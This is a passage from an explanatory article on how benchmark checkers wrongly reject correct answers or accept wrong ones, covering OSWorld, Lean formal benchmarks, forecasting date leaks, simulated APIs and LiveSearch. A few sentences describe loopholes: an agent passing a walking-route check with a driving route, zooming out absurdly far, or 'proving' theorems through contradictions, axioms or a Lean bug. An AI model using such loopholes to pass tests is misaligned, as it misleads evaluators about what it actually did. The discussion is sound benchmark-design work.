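Many of the problems arose because checkers rejected correct results that nobody had foreseen. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. Selecting both paragraphs together also changes the blank line between them, while selecting them separately does not, and the original checker accepted only one of the two results. Another task asks the agent to join two data files that each have a header row, but doesn't specify whether to keep the second file's header. The repaired checkers give full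 marks for matching any of several reference results. XLANG Lab preferred this to rewriting the instructions because it kept the tasks closer to the originals.

Some errors remained after the repairs. Epoch AI later inspected all the tasks in general use and found serious errors in about 10%. In one task, the user wants to see rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires a pick-up time of noon. In another, a spreadsheet's cells are too big to click on, and the user asks the agent to zoom out a little. The checker tests only whether the zoom level has fallen below 260%, so an agent passes even if it zooms out to an unreadable 10%. It would be better to require a range, such as 80% to 200%, though the builder would have to decide how much counts as "a little".

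Epoch AI also points out that continual repairs make higher scores harder to interpret. XLANG Lab changed most of the instructions in the 2025 update and about another 10% afterwards, so a higher score may come from a better agent or from a repair that made a task possible.

State checks also don't show how the agent got its result, so a pass may not demonstrate the skill the benchmark is supposed to test. OSWorld is meant to test the use of a screen and mouse, but Epoch AI found that agents could complete about 15% of the tasks entirely with typed commands and use scripts for much of the work in another 30%. This is a strength if the builder wants to know whether an agent can do the job by any means, but a test of screen navigation needs tasks that can't be done another way.

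Agents have since nearly saturated the repaired test, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 83.5%. Its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The checker tests the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, which can be met in any order. The best setup passed every checkpoint on 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available credit, so most of its failures were partial, which a single pass-or-fail grade would hide. Model judges decide matters such as whether an email is appropriate, and their decisions account for 11.53% of the available credit.

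Before release, the team tested whether each checker rejected correct results or accepted wrong ones. Two people independently completed every task and several strong agents attempted it, which revealed correct results that the checker rejected. Reviewers and coding agents also looked for ways to earn marks without doing the work. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the checker checks only the places along the way, an agent can pass with a driving route.

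### What a proof assistant certifies

Formal proofs avoid one limit of unit tests, which check a program on only some of its possible inputs. In a Lean benchmark, the author of a problem writes the theorem, a model supplies the proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks it. If the kernel accepts a proof of a theorem about all whole numbers, the theorem holds for every one of them.

The kernel checks the theorem as written in Lean, but it can't check whether that theorem means the same thing as the textbook problem. For example, n − 1 is less than n for every positive whole number n. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and subtraction on them stops at 0, so 0 − 1 equals 0. If the author forgets to require that n is positive, the Lean version includes the false claim that 0 is less than 0 and can't be proved. Lean also defines division by zero to give 0, which can likewise change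 a statement's meaning without causing an error.

Other mistakes make a problem too easy. An author may translate an inequality but leave out the part of the question that asks when the two sides are equal. The conditions of the theorem may also contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model can then prove the theorem without solving the original problem. This happened in an early version of CombiBench, a set of problems about counting and arrangements.

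The effect also occurs with research problems. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of problem 124 from the list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, but nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof. The proof was correct for the formal version but did not solve the intended problem.

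In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such mistakes in five widely used Lean benchmarks. They wrote programs that search for risky patterns, such as a division with no condition ruling out a zero divisor, and ran them on 13 versions of the benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in all. The programs raised 4,833 warnings and, for 398 of them, also produced a proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the theorem.

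Neither number is an error rate, because many warnings are false alarms and the 13 versions include copies of the same problems. Half of the 398 proven faults are of one kind and come from one benchmark, ProverBench. They involve axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. If a benchmark file declares the theorem to be proved as an axiom, a model can "prove" it by citing the declaration.

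Some faults were in the source, before anyone translated it. ProverBench has a problem about the whole-number solutions of

x² + y² − 1 = 4xy.

The source defines u as y − 2x and gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. But x = 0, y = 1 solves the equation and gives u = 1, so the left-hand side is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The source had swapped x and u. The left-hand side should be u + x√3, which equals 1 for this solution and matches the power for n = 0.

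Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were impossible as written. Two models had solved none of them before the correction. Afterwards, one solved three and the other solved two. Theorems that are too weak raise scores instead, and models' pass rates fell when the researchers used a version of the benchmark ProofNet with stronger, corrected statements. The two kinds of fault can partly cancel out in a total score, as false rejections and false acceptances can.

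The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without producing a kernel-checked proof. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a corrected version of Lean, listing the axioms behind every accepted proof and banning commands that bypass the kernel. Lean's developers now offer a separate checker, comparator, that enforces some of these rules.

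No such rule can settle whether the theorem means what its author intended, so someone has to compare the two versions. Language models can help find suspicious statements, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) has its AI reviewer compare the Lean version with the original paper and look for subtle differences, including in the definitions the theorem relies on. It also suggests trying special cases. For example, substituting n = 0 into the subtraction example exposes the mistake before any model spends time on a proof.

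## Weather, prices and other changing answers: fixing the date or the data

A time-varying question has a right answer that changes while its wording stays the same. A program can compare temperatures as easily as lake areas, but if a benchmark builder stores today's temperature in Paris as the reference answer, the checker will probably fail correct responses next week. The question "What is IBM's share price?" has the same problem.

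A benchmark builder can look up the correct answer again each time the test is run, or fix part of the setup, such as the date, the data or the service that supplies the data. Fixing part of the setup makes the test repeatable, but it always removes part of the original task.

### Why a stored answer stops being right

The most obvious reason an answer changes is that the underlying fact changes. The temperature in Paris changes within hours, and IBM's share price can change within a second while the exchange is open.

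A stored answer can also fail when the fact has not changed. A publisher may rewrite or delete the page that a question relies on. A weather service may start requiring an account, limit the number of requests, rename a field in its replies or close down. If the checker records only passes and failures, these problems look like mistakes by the agent.

Past figures can change too. Statistical offices publish early estimates of economic growth and revise them as more data arrive, so a question about growth in a particular quarter may have several published answers. Data services also adjust old share prices. If a company splits each share into two, many services halve its earlier prices so that charts don't show a sudden fall, and an earlier closing price of $200 becomes $100. Some also adjust for dividends, so a $2 dividend on a $200 share lowers the earlier prices by 1%, which is the entire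 error allowed by a checker with a 1% tolerance.

Finally, sources can disagree at the same moment. Temperature readings from a weather station in a Paris park and one at an airport outside the city may differ by several degrees. The highest temperature on 14 June may depend on whether the day starts at midnight Paris time or midnight Universal Time, which is 2 a.m. in Paris in summer. IBM's "latest" share price could mean the most recent trade, the last official close, a quote delayed by 15 minutes or a trade after the exchange has closed. Looking the answer up again doesn't settle these disagreements, so the question has to name the source and define the quantity.

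### How quickly a price goes stale

A tolerance seems a natural way to allow for small changes. Suppose a share's daily price changes are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2%, and the checker passes any response within 1% of the reference.

An agent that reports yesterday's price will pass if the price has since moved by no more than 1%, or half a standard deviation. This happens about 38% of the time. Over several days, rises and falls partly cancel out, so the typical change grows with the square root of the number of days. If each day's change is independent of the others, a price that is d trading days old passes with probability

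2Φ(T / (s√d)) − 1,

where T is the tolerance, s is the standard deviation of daily changes, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a five-day-old price, s√d is about 4.5%, and the probability of passing is about 18%.

The same calculation applies when the checker grades a correct response a day late. If an agent reports today's price and the checker compares it with tomorrow's, the response fails 62% of the time.

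| Tolerance | Yesterday's price passes | Five-day-old price passes | Correct answer marked a day late fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 18% | 62% |
| 2% | 68% | 35% | 32% |
| 4% | 95% | 63% | 5% |

A wider tolerance reduces false rejections caused by late marking, but it increases false acceptances of stale prices by the same amount. The checker compares only the two prices, and a one-day gap between them doesn't show whether the agent's price or the reference price is from the wrong day.

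A shorter delay helps. Four minutes is about a hundredth of a US trading day, which lasts six and a half hours. If the checker records its reference within four minutes of the response, the standard deviation of the price change is about 0.2%. The builder could then tighten the tolerance to 0.5%, so that correct answers would pass about 99% of the time and yesterday's price only about 20% of the time.

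These figures are illustrative. Real share prices have more very quiet days and more extreme days than a normal distribution would produce. Temperatures follow a daily cycle, so yesterday afternoon's reading may be closer to this afternoon's temperature than this morning's reading is. Benchmark builders should measure how fast the answers to their own questions change, as Wang and colleagues did for LiveSearch.

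### Asking about a past date

The simplest remedy is to put a date in the question. "What is IBM's share price?" becomes "What was IBM's closing price in US dollars on the New York Stock Exchange on 14 March 2025, without adjustment for later splits or dividends?" Anyone can mark answers to the dated question next year and reach the same verdict. GAIA dates its sources for the same reason.

Adding a date changes the task, however, because the agent has to find a historical record, which may involve different pages and tools from finding the current price. The answer may also have been in a model's training data, although the model is less likely to have memorized an ordinary day's closing price than a famous event. Because services revise their records, the builder should keep a copy of the page or data that supplied the reference answer.

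A builder can also set the task in the past, for example by telling the agent that today is 21 July 2024 and restricting its searches to earlier pages. Researchers often test forecasting this way because they already know the event's outcome and can mark the forecast immediately.

This second method depends on keeping later information away from the agent. If the agent is supposed to be working in July 2024, a later page could reveal the outcome it is trying to forecast, or give a later price as the "current" one, which the checker would reject. A question about IBM's closing price on a past date doesn't have this problem, because the agent can use a page written afterwards as long as its figure is right.

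### How later information gets past a date limit

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm. The researchers asked a search service about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024. The reply included a price of about $108.72 as of 23 July 2025, more than a year after the cutoff. The service had taken the price from a panel of live prices on the website TipRanks.

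Wikipedia caused a similar problem, because the search service used the current version of an article, not the one from the chosen date. A search for a chess player's rating, with the same cutoff, returned his result in a 2025 tournament. The researchers eventually blocked certain pages, including share-price pages and records of July 2024 weather in Lyon, Strasbourg and Brest.

To estimate how often this happened, Alur and colleagues had a language model look for leaks and checked 502 of its verdicts by hand. The model caught 16 of 25 real leaks and wrongly flagged 65 clean results. After correcting for these errors, they estimated that about 1.65% of 4,411 search results contained later information. Even when they assumed that the main system had no forecasting skill on the most suspicious questions, its error rose by only 0.55%.

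The rate was higher for an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. Of its news searches, 17.09% leaked, affecting 57% of the questions in the benchmark. The model appeared to set a record, but the researchers considered the result almost impossible to interpret. A builder therefore can't assume that the leakage rate measured with one agent applies to another.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) identifies other sources of leaks, such as links to related stories, unreliable publication dates and clues from what is missing. Even old pages with accurate dates can hint at later events, because a present-day search engine ranks them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7" restricted to pages from before 2022. The top results featured material that would probably not have been prominent before Hamas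 attacked Israel on that date in 2023. A search for "June 18" with the same restriction showed little sign of this bias.

Date filters still leaked in November 2026, when *ForecastGym* (2026) reported tests of three search providers:

- Tavily attached no dates to its results, so nobody could check whether its filter worked.
- Exa removed every result that it had dated after the limit, but it had no date for 61% of its results and let those through.
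- Serper still returned some results that carried dates after the limit.

Most of the leaks were final scores, company earnings and lists of product changes. These leaks made forecasts look much better than they were. The paper measures forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Google's Gemini scored 0.137 with Tavily's filtered results and 0.080 with Exa's. Both scores were far better than any model, or even the betting market, achieved with evidence gathered before the outcome.

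### Freezing the pages

*ForecastGym* concludes that researchers should capture the evidence before the outcome is known. Later agents can then use this fixed, dated snapshot instead of the live web, so they all work from the same evidence, with no later information added. But benchmark builders have to plan ahead, since a search engine can't reliably reconstruct last year's web.

A snapshot also limits agents to what the builder saved. An agent that looks for a useful source the builder didn't save will find nothing, and may score lower because it searched more imaginatively than the builder did. Saving more pages reduces this problem but costs more.

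Testing on frozen data also doesn't show whether an agent finds the current value. Suppose a saved weather page gives the temperature in Paris as 18°C. An agent that opens the page for every question will pass each rerun of the test, but so will one that opened it once and keeps repeating the stored answer. The second agent would give users the wrong temperature within hours. The snapshot also doesn't test whether an agent can handle a live page that is unavailable or needs a login.

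### Replaying a changing world

A single snapshot is a poor fit for office work because messages and records change all day. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05* (Sahu and Arora, 2026) uses the example of a fault in a payments service. The alarm sounds at 18:42 and an engineer acknowledges it at 18:47. At 19:05, the engineer asks an agent for the incident's status and timeline, and whether a fix is in progress. The right answer is that the incident is acknowledged, its timeline has three entries and nobody has started a fix.

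By the end of the evening, the incident is resolved, the timeline has ten entries and a colleague has merged a fix. If the builder took the reference answer from a snapshot made then, the checker would fail an agent that answered correctly at 19:05 and pass one that described events that hadn't happened yet.

The incident record was created at 18:42 and people kept adding to it, so deleting every record created after 19:05 doesn't remove all the later information. Sahu and Arora of Microsoft built a system that rebuilds each record in two stages. Fixed rules first remove later timeline entries and blank out any field that had no value yet, such as the time of resolution. A language model then infers what the rules can't determine, such as whether the status was "triggered" or "acknowledged", and rewrites any description that mentions later events.

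The system does this in advance for every moment on the timeline and stores the differences from the final version. During a test, it only has to look up the differences for the chosen moment and hide anything the person asking isn't allowed to see, so two agents tested at the same moment get identical data.

The incident, the people and their messages are all artificial. The system generates them from material such as support tickets and interview notes, so it has a complete record of what happened and can write the expected answers itself. Sahu and Arora report promising early use but no measurements of how faithfully the rebuilt records match the intended past, and they list this check as a problem still to solve. If the language model leaves a hint of the later fix in a description, the replay will leak later information, as a date filter does.

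### Simulating the service

Agents often get weather and prices through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. A benchmark builder can replace the live API with a simulated one whose replies don't depend on the outside world.

The need for this became clear with ToolBench, a 2023 benchmark in which models answer requests by calling thousands of real APIs. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, repeated four of ToolBench's original experiments months later, and all four scores were noticeably lower. When the researchers tested the APIs directly, only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Most of the rest failed because the API was unavailable, and some because the caller lacked authorisation. When the researchers switched off up to half of the working tools, scores fell considerably. A model tested later could therefore look worse than an equally good model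 tested earlier.

StableToolBench replaced the live APIs with a server that handles each call in up to three steps:

1. It looks for a saved reply to the same call with the same arguments.
2. If it finds none, it tries the real API.
3. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a plausible reply, using the API's documentation and up to five saved examples of real calls.

The server saves every new reply for next time. By February 2024, it had about 165,000 saved replies.

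This kept the benchmark running, but the replies did not form a consistent picture of the world. An agent asked whether Paris is warmer than Rome could receive a temperature saved in February for one city and a real one from May for the other, or a temperature that GPT-4 Turbo made up. A checker can test whether the agent used these replies correctly, but not whether Paris was warmer.

Guo and colleagues also had to fix the list of tasks. ToolBench had used a language model to label each task solvable or unsolvable, and it automatically passed any attempt at an unsolvable one. Over six runs on the same 200 tasks, the model labelled between 116 and 168 of them solvable. In one run, the pass rate was 50.5%, although the model judge marked only 17 responses as having solved their task. StableToolBench had three stronger models vote on each task and kept 765 of the original 1,100.

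Kim, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2024) object in *SEAL* that a simulator still adds random variation if it writes replies during a test. SEAL, their successor to StableToolBench, never calls the real APIs. GPT-4 simulates every reply, and the system stores it for reuse. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 may fabricate information, but they consider reliable replies essential for a benchmark. SEAL is therefore more repeatable than StableToolBench but less like the services people use.

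Researchers were still using StableToolBench in 2026. *ParaTool* (2026), which tests a new way of teaching models to use tools, lists the same problems with live APIs: they go offline, limit the number of calls and change the format of their replies.

A service that never fails is also unrealistic, since agents in everyday use have to cope with failures. *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026) describes a way to introduce changes that the builder controls. A language model proposes changes to the simulated world, such as retiring an API or creating an outage, and a program makes them. The model is instructed to keep the changes realistic and fair and to suggest workarounds where possible. Because the builder knows exactly what changed, a checker can test whether the agent adapted.

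### Checking the request instead of the reply

A builder who mainly wants to know whether a model can use a weather API may not need a temperature at all. The reference for "What is the temperature in Paris, in Celsius?" could be the call itself:

`get_temperature(city="Paris", unit="celsius")`

A reference answer that gives a function name and arguments stays correct whatever the weather. The checker only has to compare them with the model's, without contacting the API.

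Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, use this method to compare models. Their checker converts each function call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured representation of the code, so differences such as extra spaces don't matter. According to *Notation Matters* (2026), the leaderboard's fourth version still checks calls with fixed rules and no model judge.

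The leaderboard originally used a second method as well, which ran the model's call and the reference call and compared the results. One item, reproduced in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, shows how the two methods can differ. A loaded die has a 60% chance of rolling a six, and the user wants to know the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference call is

`calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

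A model could instead call the function with k=15 and p=0.4 to get the chance of exactly 15 rolls that aren't sixes. Both calls describe the same event and return the same result, about 0.13%. A checker that compares results would pass the second call if it allowed for rounding, but one that compares arguments would fail it. Comparing results accepts a wider range of approaches, but it requires a function that works and gives a stable result.

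Calls to live web services met neither condition reliably. *Granite-Function Calling Model* (2024), IBM's account of a model it tested on the leaderboard, reports "significant brittleness" in this part because APIs were unavailable or limited the number of calls. Gorilla, the Berkeley project that runs the leaderboard, also had to update the reference answers for these tests. Its *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard Updates (v1.3)* (2025) records the removal of all the tests that worked by running calls, but gives no reason. The difficulties with live services are a likely explanation.

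Some categories on the leaderboard still have "live" in their names, which has caused confusion. *Notation Matters* leaves them out, saying that they depend on public APIs whose replies change. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) describes them as questions from real users, and marks the calls without running them on live services. The second account better matches Patil and colleagues' description of functions and prompts contributed by users. Anyone choosing tests from the leaderboard should check how each category is marked rather than rely on its name.

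The leaderboard still uses live data in a newer category that tests web search. The project's installation guide, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists registering with a commercial search service as a step for running this category. Its results can therefore change as the web changes, even if the model and the questions stay the same.

Checking the call also leaves out what happens after it. A model may request the temperature correctly and then report the "feels like" figure, or give yesterday's reading because it misread the date in the reply. If the model gets the temperature from a website instead of calling the expected function, there is no call to compare. The method is most useful for testing whether a model can translate a request into a precise command. A benchmark builder can add a simulated reply to test whether the model also reads the result correctly.

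### Replacing the questions

Another problem with frozen questions is that newer models may learn the answers in training. Builders can respond by regularly writing new questions about recent events. *LiveBrowseComp*, which limits the age of its facts to 90 days, shows how much work this takes.

Its builders started with six regularly updated databases, covering news, films, video games, sports, earthquakes and software security flaws. The records are dated, so the builders could select recent events, and they dropped the best-known ones because models might learn about those quickly. After annotators wrote the questions, reviewers looked for older pages that could replace the recent evidence, and a question was removed if they could replace all of it. Three other people then tried to answer each remaining question, and the builders removed it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.

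Much of this work has to be repeated for every new edition, but recent questions can change which model looks best. Among the downloadable models the researchers tested, GLM 5.1 had the highest score on the older BrowseComp benchmark, at 68.0, and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, at 51.4. On the new questions, DeepSeek scored 37.6 and GLM 33.9. The researchers attribute such reversals to differences in how much of the older test each model could answer from memory.

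Replacing questions makes progress harder to track. If this year's models score higher than last year's, the models may have improved or the new questions may be easier. A builder can separate these effects by running older models on the new set, if those models are still available. LiveBrowseComp also archives each edition so that researchers can run new models on old questions, although the new models may have learned the answers by then.

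LiveBrowseComp asks questions about recent events but excludes any whose answer might change within the 90 days, such as a film's total box-office takings, a league table or a chart position. An agent therefore has to find recent facts, but it never has to notice that a figure is out of date. Testing that requires reference answers that are updated when the facts change.

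## Recomputing the right answer at grading time

A benchmark builder can keep reference answers up to date without changing the question by storing a program that finds the answer instead of the answer itself. For "What was IBM's latest closing price?", the program would request IBM's daily prices from a data service and pick out the most recent close. The program runs on the day of marking, and the checker compares the response with this recomputed reference.

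Recomputing the answer at grading time saves the builder from writing new questions, but nobody reviews each new answer before the checker uses it. So the program has to retrieve the right figure, from a reliable source and for the right moment, every time it runs.

### What LiveSearch stores

Wang and colleagues designed their benchmark, LiveSearch, around such programs. Its questions are about current financial data, and one asks for the latest closing price of Beijing Automotive, a car maker listed in Hong Kong. A question like this has the following parts:

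| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question text | A request for the closing price on the latest trading day |
| Data call | A request to the data service for the company's daily prices up to a cutoff date |
| Extraction rule | Take the row with the most recent trading date, read the closing price and round it to a fixed number of decimals |
| Matching rule | How close a reply must be to pass |
| Daily run | Update the cutoff date, repeat the call and apply the extraction rule |
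| Dated snapshot | That day's answer, its unrounded value, the date it belongs to and the exact request |

Each day, the software changes only the dates in the data call. The question text never contains a calendar date, so the same question has a new right answer whenever the price moves. The extraction rule can't contain conditions or formulas, so the same data always produce the same answer.

Most questions, including all 109 in the audit described below, use an approximate matching rule. A reply passes if it agrees with the reference when both have the same number of decimals, or if the relative difference is within a fixed tolerance. A reply with the wrong sign always fails.

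Each snapshot stays unchanged after the day it is created, and anyone who publishes a score has to say which snapshot the score is based on. If a snapshot lacks an answer for any question in use, the marking software stops with an error instead of using an older answer.

Wang and colleagues created the programs before the questions. Their software called the data tools and listed every value that an extraction rule could pick out of the replies. A language model chose the values worth asking about and wrote a question and answer for each. The software rejected a question if the model's answer differed from the program's by more than 1%. It then reused the accepted wording for other companies by changing the names and codes. This produced 3,320 questions, far more than experts could have written in the same time.

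LiveSearch excludes data that change by the minute, because two runs on the same day would give different answers. It therefore tests whether an agent can find the latest settled figure, not a live quote. The software also leaves out a question on any day when the service has no data for it. On 16 September 2026, the programs returned answers for 109 of the 153 questions in the pool.

### How quickly the answers changed

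Wang and colleagues compared the snapshots for 14, 15 and 16 September, using the 109 questions that had an answer on all three days. The reference answer changed at least once for 76 of them. It changed for 67 questions between the 14th and 15th and for 69 between the 15th and 16th.

The proportion of answers that changed depends heavily on the mix of questions. The answers to all 18 questions about US shares changed, as did those to 45 of the 54 about Hong Kong shares, but interest rates barely moved.

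An old answer can still pass if it is close enough to the new reference. To allow for this, the researchers submitted each day's reference answers as if an agent had given them a day later. The previous day's answer failed on 66 of the 109 questions on 15 September and on 68 on 16 September. On each day, only one old answer passed after its reference had changed. In the simplified model of share prices, the previous day's price passed 38% of the time with a 1% tolerance. One likely reason is that some LiveSearch questions concern trading volumes and daily price changes, which vary far more than prices do.

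A model that had memorised the answers for 14 September would have scored 39% the next day and 35% the day after, because some of the figures had hardly changed. A benchmark builder who wants to know whether agents look up current values should therefore report separate scores for the questions whose answers have changed.

Four of the answers from 14 September were wrong on the 15th and right again on the 16th. In three cases, the figure had returned to its earlier value. The fourth answer was the daily change in a Hong Kong share price. The unrounded changes on the three days were −0.01, 0.005 and −0.005 Hong Kong dollars, which the program rounded to −0.01, 0.01 and −0.01. The old answer therefore matched the rounded reference on the 16th, although the price had changed by a different amount. A correct answer is only indirect evidence that an agent found the current value.

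Rounding can also hide a change completely. Another share's opening price fell from 0.039 to 0.038 Hong Kong dollars, a drop of 2.6%, but the reference was 0.04 on all three days.

### Three dates for one answer

A question about the "latest" figure involves up to three different dates, which Wang and colleagues call clocks. The benchmark date is the day the test is set, and the agent's instructions include it. The request cutoff is the last date for which the program requests data. The observed period is the date the returned figure belongs to. These were the dates for three kinds of question in the 16 September snapshot.

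| Question | Benchmark date | Request cutoff | Observed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a US share | 16 September | 15 September | 15 September |
| Trading volume of a Hong Kong share | 16 September | 16 September | 15 September |
| Chinese bank deposit rate | 16 September | 16 September | 15 January |

For US shares, the program uses the last session with settled prices, which was the previous day's. For the Hong Kong share, it requested data up to the 16th, but the service's latest figure was from the 15th. The deposit rate was eight months old but still current, because no newer rate had replaced it.

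An agent can find an accurate figure and still fail by choosing the wrong date. For one thinly traded Hong Kong share, public web pages showed zero trades for the current day, and agents reported zero. The grading program counted only days with trades, so it used the volume from an earlier session as the reference answer. A prompt with the word "latest" should specify whether it means the latest calendar day, the latest day with trades or the latest published figure.

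The observed period also helps the builder find faults in the daily run. Of the 33 references that stayed the same throughout the audit, 17 came from newer data that gave the same answer, and 16 came from data with no newer date. If a snapshot stored only the answers, the builder couldn't distinguish these two cases from each other or from a program that had stopped updating.

### Reading both values at the same moment

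A recomputed reference is fair only if it describes the same moment as the agent's answer. *FinSearchComp* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) has 635 questions written by financial experts. For each time-sensitive question, such as IBM's latest closing price, the experts prepared code to retrieve the current answer. But the retrieved answer may describe a different moment from the agent's, because time passes between the response and the grading, some data services publish prices late, and most can't supply the price at a particular second.

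Hu and colleagues therefore ran these questions only after the relevant market had closed, when the agent and the code should find the same final price. This works well for shares but less well for exchange rates and gold, which FinSearchComp also covers, because they trade almost continuously during the week. To allow for this, the benchmark uses a different margin of error for each type of asset.

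*MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of changing answers. Its 231 tasks are for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Of its 84 different checkers, 48 fetch the current answer when the task is graded, such as the price of a flight on a future date, the weather in a particular place or the number of open issues in a software project.

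A flight's price can change between the agent's search and the checker's, and a lookup at marking time doesn't show the price the agent saw. If such changes often made correct answers fail, agents should have passed a smaller share of the live checks than of the checks with fixed answers. But nine of the 15 models for which Luo and colleagues report both figures passed a larger share of the live checks. This is only weak evidence that timing caused few errors, because the live and fixed checks belong to different tasks.

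To reduce the gap, a builder can produce the reference while the agent is working. In Yin, Shen and colleagues' *LiveMCP-101* (2025), each of the 101 tasks has a stored plan that lists the tools to call, the exact settings for each call and any code needed to process the results. One task is to list the five newest unresolved issues in Kubernetes, a large software project. Its plan is to search for open issues, sort them by creation date and write the first five to a file. A second agent follows the plan while the tested agent attempts the task without it, and the second agent's result becomes the reference.

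Experts spent about 120 hours revising the plans, and the team ran each plan at least three times to check it. The plans average 5.4 tool calls, so they can handle tasks too complicated for a single data request. But the reference agent is a language model, GPT-4.1, and if it misreads a result or skips a step, the reference will be wrong. The two agents can also finish at different times, since the reference agent may complete its short plan while the tested agent, which can take up to 30 rounds, is still choosing tools.

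The timing is easiest to control when the checker makes both requests itself. *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) includes an early example, a weather test in a set called ToolBench. This set is unrelated to the ToolBench that StableToolBench replaced. The model had to turn a plain-language question into a request to OpenWeather, a weather data service. The checker then compared the response to that request with the response to a reference request. If the temperature in Paris rose overnight, it rose in both responses. GPT-4 failed 19% of the 100 cases, mostly by filling in the wrong values, such as the wrong place. The test ended with the request, so it didn't test whether a model could read the weather data correctly and report it to a user.

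A builder who wants to test the whole task could record the right answer throughout the agent's run. If the prompt asks for the current temperature at a named weather station in Paris, the checker could read the station's temperature when the agent starts and every minute until it replies. If the readings range from 18.2°C to 18.6°C, the checker would pass any answer in that range. It would accept a correct reading no matter when the agent looked. It would also accept a reading that was out of date by the time the agent replied, so the method works best when agents are quick or the temperature changes slowly.

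### One definition among several

Getting the timing right doesn't help if the program calculates a different quantity from the one the agent reasonably thought was wanted. This caused many of the agents' mistakes on LiveSearch. For example, data services adjust a Hong Kong share's past prices for splits and dividends in different ways, so an agent could copy a price correctly from a public website and still fail. Agents also estimated the value of a day's trading in a US share by multiplying the number of shares traded by the closing price, but the reference used the reported value, which depends on the price of each trade during the day.

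Wang and colleagues treat these as failures to match a precise definition, and say such questions separate strong agents from weak ones well. That is fair if the question states the definition. If the wording also fits the agent's method, the failure is a false rejection, and the score partly measures whether the agent happens to use the same convention as the data service. LiveSearch is at risk of this because a language model wrote the questions from the programs. The check on the model's stated answer can't reveal a second reading of the question, because the model had already seen the data and the extraction rule.

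FinSearchComp's experts instead avoided figures that institutions calculate differently, including one kind of adjusted share price, and specified the definition when a term had several meanings. One or two other experts then answered each question without seeing the reference answer. These steps probably prevented many correct answers from being marked wrong, but they also removed some of the confusing figures analysts have to deal with at work. The whole benchmark took about 240 hours of experts' time.

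A program can also fail to match its question because of a simple mistake. One LiveMCP-101 task asks for the first five YouTube results for "AI-generated art tools" and the number of views per minute of video for each. The plan printed in the paper searches for "AI art generator tutorial" instead. If the reference agent follows that plan, an agent that searches for the phrase in the task could find five different videos and fail. Running the plan three times wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the plan would work each time.

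#### Errors in the source

The data service may be wrong too. Hu and colleagues compared several sources for each answer and found inconsistencies and calculation errors even in well-known professional databases. A program that uses only one source will repeat that source's errors every day until someone notices.

Such an error lowers an agent's score only when the agent finds the right figure in a different service from the one the program uses. An agent that uses the same service will make the same mistake and pass. In LiveSearch, the sources always differ because the agents have only web search and a tool for opening pages. Six recent models scored between 70.9% and 76.7% this way, and their errors include cases where the public web and the professional service disagreed.

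For instance, some agents took the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds from a financial data aggregator, which gave 1.247%. LiveSearch counted this as wrong because the official figure was 1.2439%, a difference of only about 0.003 percentage points. The error matters to someone who needs the official yield, but hardly to someone who wants a general idea of Chinese interest rates.

LiveSearch's data service is also closed to most outsiders. Wang and colleagues describe its tools in detail, share the dated snapshots and offer controlled access for testing. Other researchers can use a snapshot to re-mark old replies, but they can't run the programs themselves, check the service's figures or keep the benchmark going if the company withdraws access. Benchmark builders can avoid this by using public sources such as weather agencies and statistical offices, but the benchmark would then cover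 fewer subjects.

### Comparing scores from different days

Suppose one model scores 70% on LiveSearch in September and another scores 75% in December. Even if the questions are identical, the answers and web pages are different, so the five-point gap could come from the models or from the dates. Wang and colleagues therefore require all scores in a ranking to come from the same questions and the same snapshot date.

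Their own data show how much can change in two days. They compared the results of three models on 14 and 16 September, using 85 questions. They left out 15 September because the tool for opening web pages was not working that day. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 57 questions correctly on each date, but 11 of the 57 were different.

The changing reference answers explain only part of this. For 29 of the 85 questions, the reference was the same on both dates. On these, DeepSeek lost six correct answers, GLM-5.3 lost five and Kimi K3 lost three, and none of them gained any. Each model ran only once per date, so some of the losses may be due to chance. But all of the changes were in the same direction, so the web or the search tools may also have become less helpful between the two dates.

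Researchers can use a snapshot of the reference answers to mark old replies again, for example after fixing a fault in the checker, but not to measure how a new model would have done on the day it was taken. A new model tested in December will find December's prices, and a checker using the September snapshot will mark them wrong. To compare the new model fairly with an older one, researchers have to run both on the same day or freeze the web pages as well as the answers.

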